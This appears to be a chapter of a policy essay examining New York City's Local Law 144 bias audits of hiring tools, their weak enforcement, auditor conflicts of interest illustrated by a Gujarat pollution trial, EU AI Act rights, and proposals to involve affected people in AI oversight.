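Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, though a general notice on its website is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

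The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 45 percent of a decision on a tool's score and 55 percent on a recruiter's rating needs no audit, but a competitor that uses the same software and reverses the weights does. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't tell which employer the law covers.

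### The impact ratio

The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 45 percent of men and 30 percent of women. The ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, so 0.67 would normally justify a closer look. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has met its duty and can keep using the tool, although someone could still sue it under other discrimination laws.

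The city's rules illustrate this with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and the rules require nothing further of the employer. Such figures can also be unstable. Only 3 of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, and one more would have raised their ratio to 0.44.

When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a ninth of men's.

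Like the share of each group that Amsterdam's welfare model flagged, even an accurate impact ratio doesn't show how often the tool was wrong. The audit has to cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. Cen and Alur add that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the system and what evidence to collect.

### Few audits, with gaps in them

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as job seekers would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13.

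The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have put the audit where the students didn't find it. Employers with bad results may have decided that a fine would cost less than a lawsuit that used the audit as evidence. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, and discrimination cases can cost much more. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to a given employer. The researchers call this "null compliance" because they could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't.

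*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger search for every audit published by November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, posted by 31 organizations. Only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies had one. The city kept no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

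The two studies' findings are compatible, although they seem to disagree. In the first, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8, while in the second, 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, because it has to cover each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If 4 percent of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, 56 percent of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. However, employers with the worst results had the strongest reason not to publish their audits.

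Missing data make even the published ratios doubtful. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

In an invented example, a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50 percent of the most selected group, so the ratio is 0.80. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27 to 60 percent, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.20. Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers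 acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

The rules allow test data instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too few records, and about one in six audit reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the scores at random, so the results had nothing to do with the tool. Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies. The audit an applicant reads may therefore be based mostly on people who applied elsewhere, and audits often don't show how much of the data came from each company.

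Consumer Reports took part in the first study, and its summary, *New Research*, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents. The audits have been more useful to researchers, who had the time to collect them and the training to notice what was missing.

### Complaints from people who do not know

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit.

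To make such a report, an applicant has to know that the employer used a tool. The notice is supposed to tell her, but an employer that illegally gives no notice also keeps her from learning that she has something to complain about. Even if she finds out, she doesn't know whether the tool carried enough weight in the decision for the law to apply, so she can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. She also never meets the other applicants the tool rejected, so they can't compare their results as Uber's drivers did.

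In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the law's first two years. According to Hoodline (2026), the department had received two complaints about hiring tools in that time. The number was low partly because complaints got lost. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

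The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the data. All 32 companies had published audits, and the department had relied on lists compiled by Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union to identify them. The review therefore left out employers that had published nothing, which were the most likely to be breaking the law.

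The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But it had received only two complaints and had reviewed companies that had at least tried to comply, so it was unlikely to see such evidence. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a way to find unreported violations, the two recommendations that would have most helped applicants who don't know a tool is being used. Timko and Schmidt's employer sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper, which advises the companies under scrutiny, describes the same failures.

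Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, because the law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't require anyone to complain first.

The department became more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine set out a strategy that relies on enforcing existing laws a week before he appeared at a City Council hearing in October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers,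 NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

With more investigators, the department could rely less on complaints by asking employers directly which tools they use and how much weight they give them. But without a pass mark, it would still only be enforcing a duty to publish. Since January 2026, Illinois has gone further by prohibiting discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well as requiring notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Applicants there still have to discover that a tool is biased, but they have more to gain from doing so than applicants in New York City.

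### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

An auditor under Local Law 144 may not have helped build or sell the tool, and may not have a financial stake in the employer or vendor. But *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) points out that the employer must hire the auditor. An auditor who reports unfavorable results may therefore lose the next year's work. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and none of its published audits recorded a failure.

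A trial in Gujarat, India, shows how much this arrangement can distort results. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of an alternative at 473 plants, run with the state's environmental regulator. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke, while independent measurements found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

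For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed how the audits worked:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so their incentives must have mattered more than their competence. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

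New York could copy all of this. Employers could pay into a fund, and the department could assign the auditors and have someone recalculate a sample of the ratios. The Comptroller's review of 32 companies was already somewhat like a re-check, but it covered only the published documents, not the underlying data.

The benefits might be smaller than in Gujarat. A factory there that exceeded the legal limit had a reason to cut its emissions once the regulator knew the true figure. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, so an employer whose new auditor finds a ratio of 0.5 would not be violating it. There is also no sign of false reporting on Gujarat's scale, since about half of New York's published audits already include a ratio below 0.8. Missing audits and poor data seem to be the larger problems, and the central fund would help with those only if the city also decided which employers had to take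 part.

The trial made auditors more honest without involving the people who breathed the factories' smoke. Similarly, the threat of a government audit reduced theft from road projects in Java.

### Explanations under European law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Article 27 requires some organizations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use such a system. This requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, so it wouldn't apply to the companies subject to Local Law 144.

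The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It then notifies a regulator of the results. Before using its model, a city in Rotterdam's position would have had to write down that single mothers might face needless investigations, or be held responsible later for omitting that risk.

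Affected people have no guaranteed part in this. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) notes that the Act encourages their participation only "where appropriate". *Working with Community Support Organizations* summarizes a study of Article 27 carried out with CECU, a Spanish consumer federation. The study argues that an assessment needs diverse public participation, transparency and enforcement to protect anyone. This is sensible, but the study drew on interviews with academics, officials, campaigners and a journalist, and nobody has yet been able to observe how deployers behave under the duty.

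Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer relied on a high-risk system in a decision that significantly affects her and that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions in which a human makes the final choice, as the caseworkers did in Rotterdam.

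Most of these rights have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for listed uses such as hiring and welfare now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The December 2027 duties include the impact assessment and the requirement that deployers tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. This notice would address the central weakness of New York's complaint system. Article 86 belongs to a separate chapter on remedies, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system and may be of little practical use before December 2027.

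Europeans already have an older right under data protection law, which the EU's Court of Justice strengthened in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had supplied the assessment, how it had reached the result. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step in the calculation would be enough. Dun & Bradstreet might instead show her how far the result would have changed with different personal data. Pepita Ceelie got something like this from the journalists' reconstruction of Rotterdam's model.

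Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the details were trade secrets. The court ruled that a company can't withhold information just by making that claim. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. This improves access for people facing a vendor, but each of them may have to fight a legal case to get it. The data protection right also applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case, the court interpreted this broadly and counted a credit score as such a decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A caseworker's independent review could still put a decision outside the rule.

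### What groups can demand

An explanation can help a person correct her own file, but it can't reveal whether a system makes errors more often for some groups than for others. European law offers much less to people who want to investigate such differences together than to individuals seeking an explanation.

| Demand | An affected person | An organization |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of one decision | Yes | Only on someone's behalf |
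| A complaint to the AI regulator | Yes | Yes |
| A court case for many people at once | No | Yes, if it is an approved consumer organization |
| A say in the rights impact assessment | If the deployer invites her | If the deployer invites it |
| Error rates for different groups | No general right | No general right |

The court cases in the third row protect consumers, so such a case could more easily help a bank's customers than welfare recipients. Employers must inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but that duty is also postponed, and it doesn't oblige employers to negotiate.

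Organizations can get around the limit in the last row by collecting many individual answers, as Worker Info Exchange did with drivers' data requests. This is much harder for welfare recipients, because each has perhaps one score, while a driver has thousands of trips. Requiring deployers to publish each group's error rates would be far less work for everyone than hundreds of separate requests. New York's law goes partway by requiring employers to publish comparisons between groups, but those comparisons leave out errors.

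### Giving affected people a seat

Two proposals from 2026 would involve affected people earlier, before they have a decision to complain about. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems*, by Anna Lenhart, proposes that the US government recruit people who are subject to AI decisions. The agency that handles federal purchasing would involve them when buying systems for consequential decisions, and the federal standards institute would involve them when developing standards. Congress could add similar programs to new regulations.

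The model is the Food and Drug Administration's Patient Representative Program, which trains patients to advise on drugs. FDA officials came to see the value of patients' knowledge after people with AIDS campaigned for a say in how drugs were developed. Patient representatives now advise on questions including how to design a trial, which outcomes to measure and how to weigh risks against benefits. Lenhart argues that AI systems involve similar choices. Different measures of fairness can conflict, as they did in Amsterdam, and she wants the people affected to help choose between them.

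The comparison with drugs has limits. A patient usually knows which drug she is taking and whether she feels better, whereas a rejected applicant may not know that software rejected her. Representatives would need both training and data about a system's results. The drug regulator can also refuse to approve a drug, so it has a reason to listen to patients, and companies have a reason to care what patients think. Federal buyers have comparable power over a vendor that wants a contract, but the standards institute's AI framework is voluntary. Purchasing is therefore the more promising place to start, for the same reason that Oakland reviews surveillance technology before buying it.

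Lenhart acknowledges the danger of "participation washing", or consulting people only for show. Federal representatives could have as little power as Amsterdam's Participation Council unless buyers had to respond publicly when they rejected the representatives' advice.

The second proposal concerns what auditors should ask. Ragnedda and Ruiu start from an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did this competently, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Replacing cost with a better measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

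They propose adding a "power test" to the usual statistics. Auditors would establish who chose the system's goal and what alternatives they considered, who controls the data and the model, who gains from the system and who suffers from its errors, and who can contest a decision and get it corrected. Affected communities would have a say over the goal before the system was used. The EU could do this by making community participation compulsory in rights impact assessments for important public systems.

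People without technical training can help answer most of these questions. The benefit recipients in Amsterdam did so when they objected to the city's search for irregular applications. An ordinary bias audit would not have addressed that objection, because the search itself is outside its scope.

The health care example also shows why the power test can't replace the statistics. Researchers exposed the fault by comparing patients' scores with how ill they were. A panel told that the algorithm predicted costs might have found that reasonable, unless someone on it knew that Black patients received less care for the same illness. Patients could have supplied that knowledge, and the researchers' figures showed how much it mattered. Ragnedda and Ruiu want to build their questions into existing assessments and purchasing reviews, which would avoid more bureaucracy. But if a deployer answers the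 questions itself and no one is entitled to reject its answers, it could complete the form and keep using the system unchanged.
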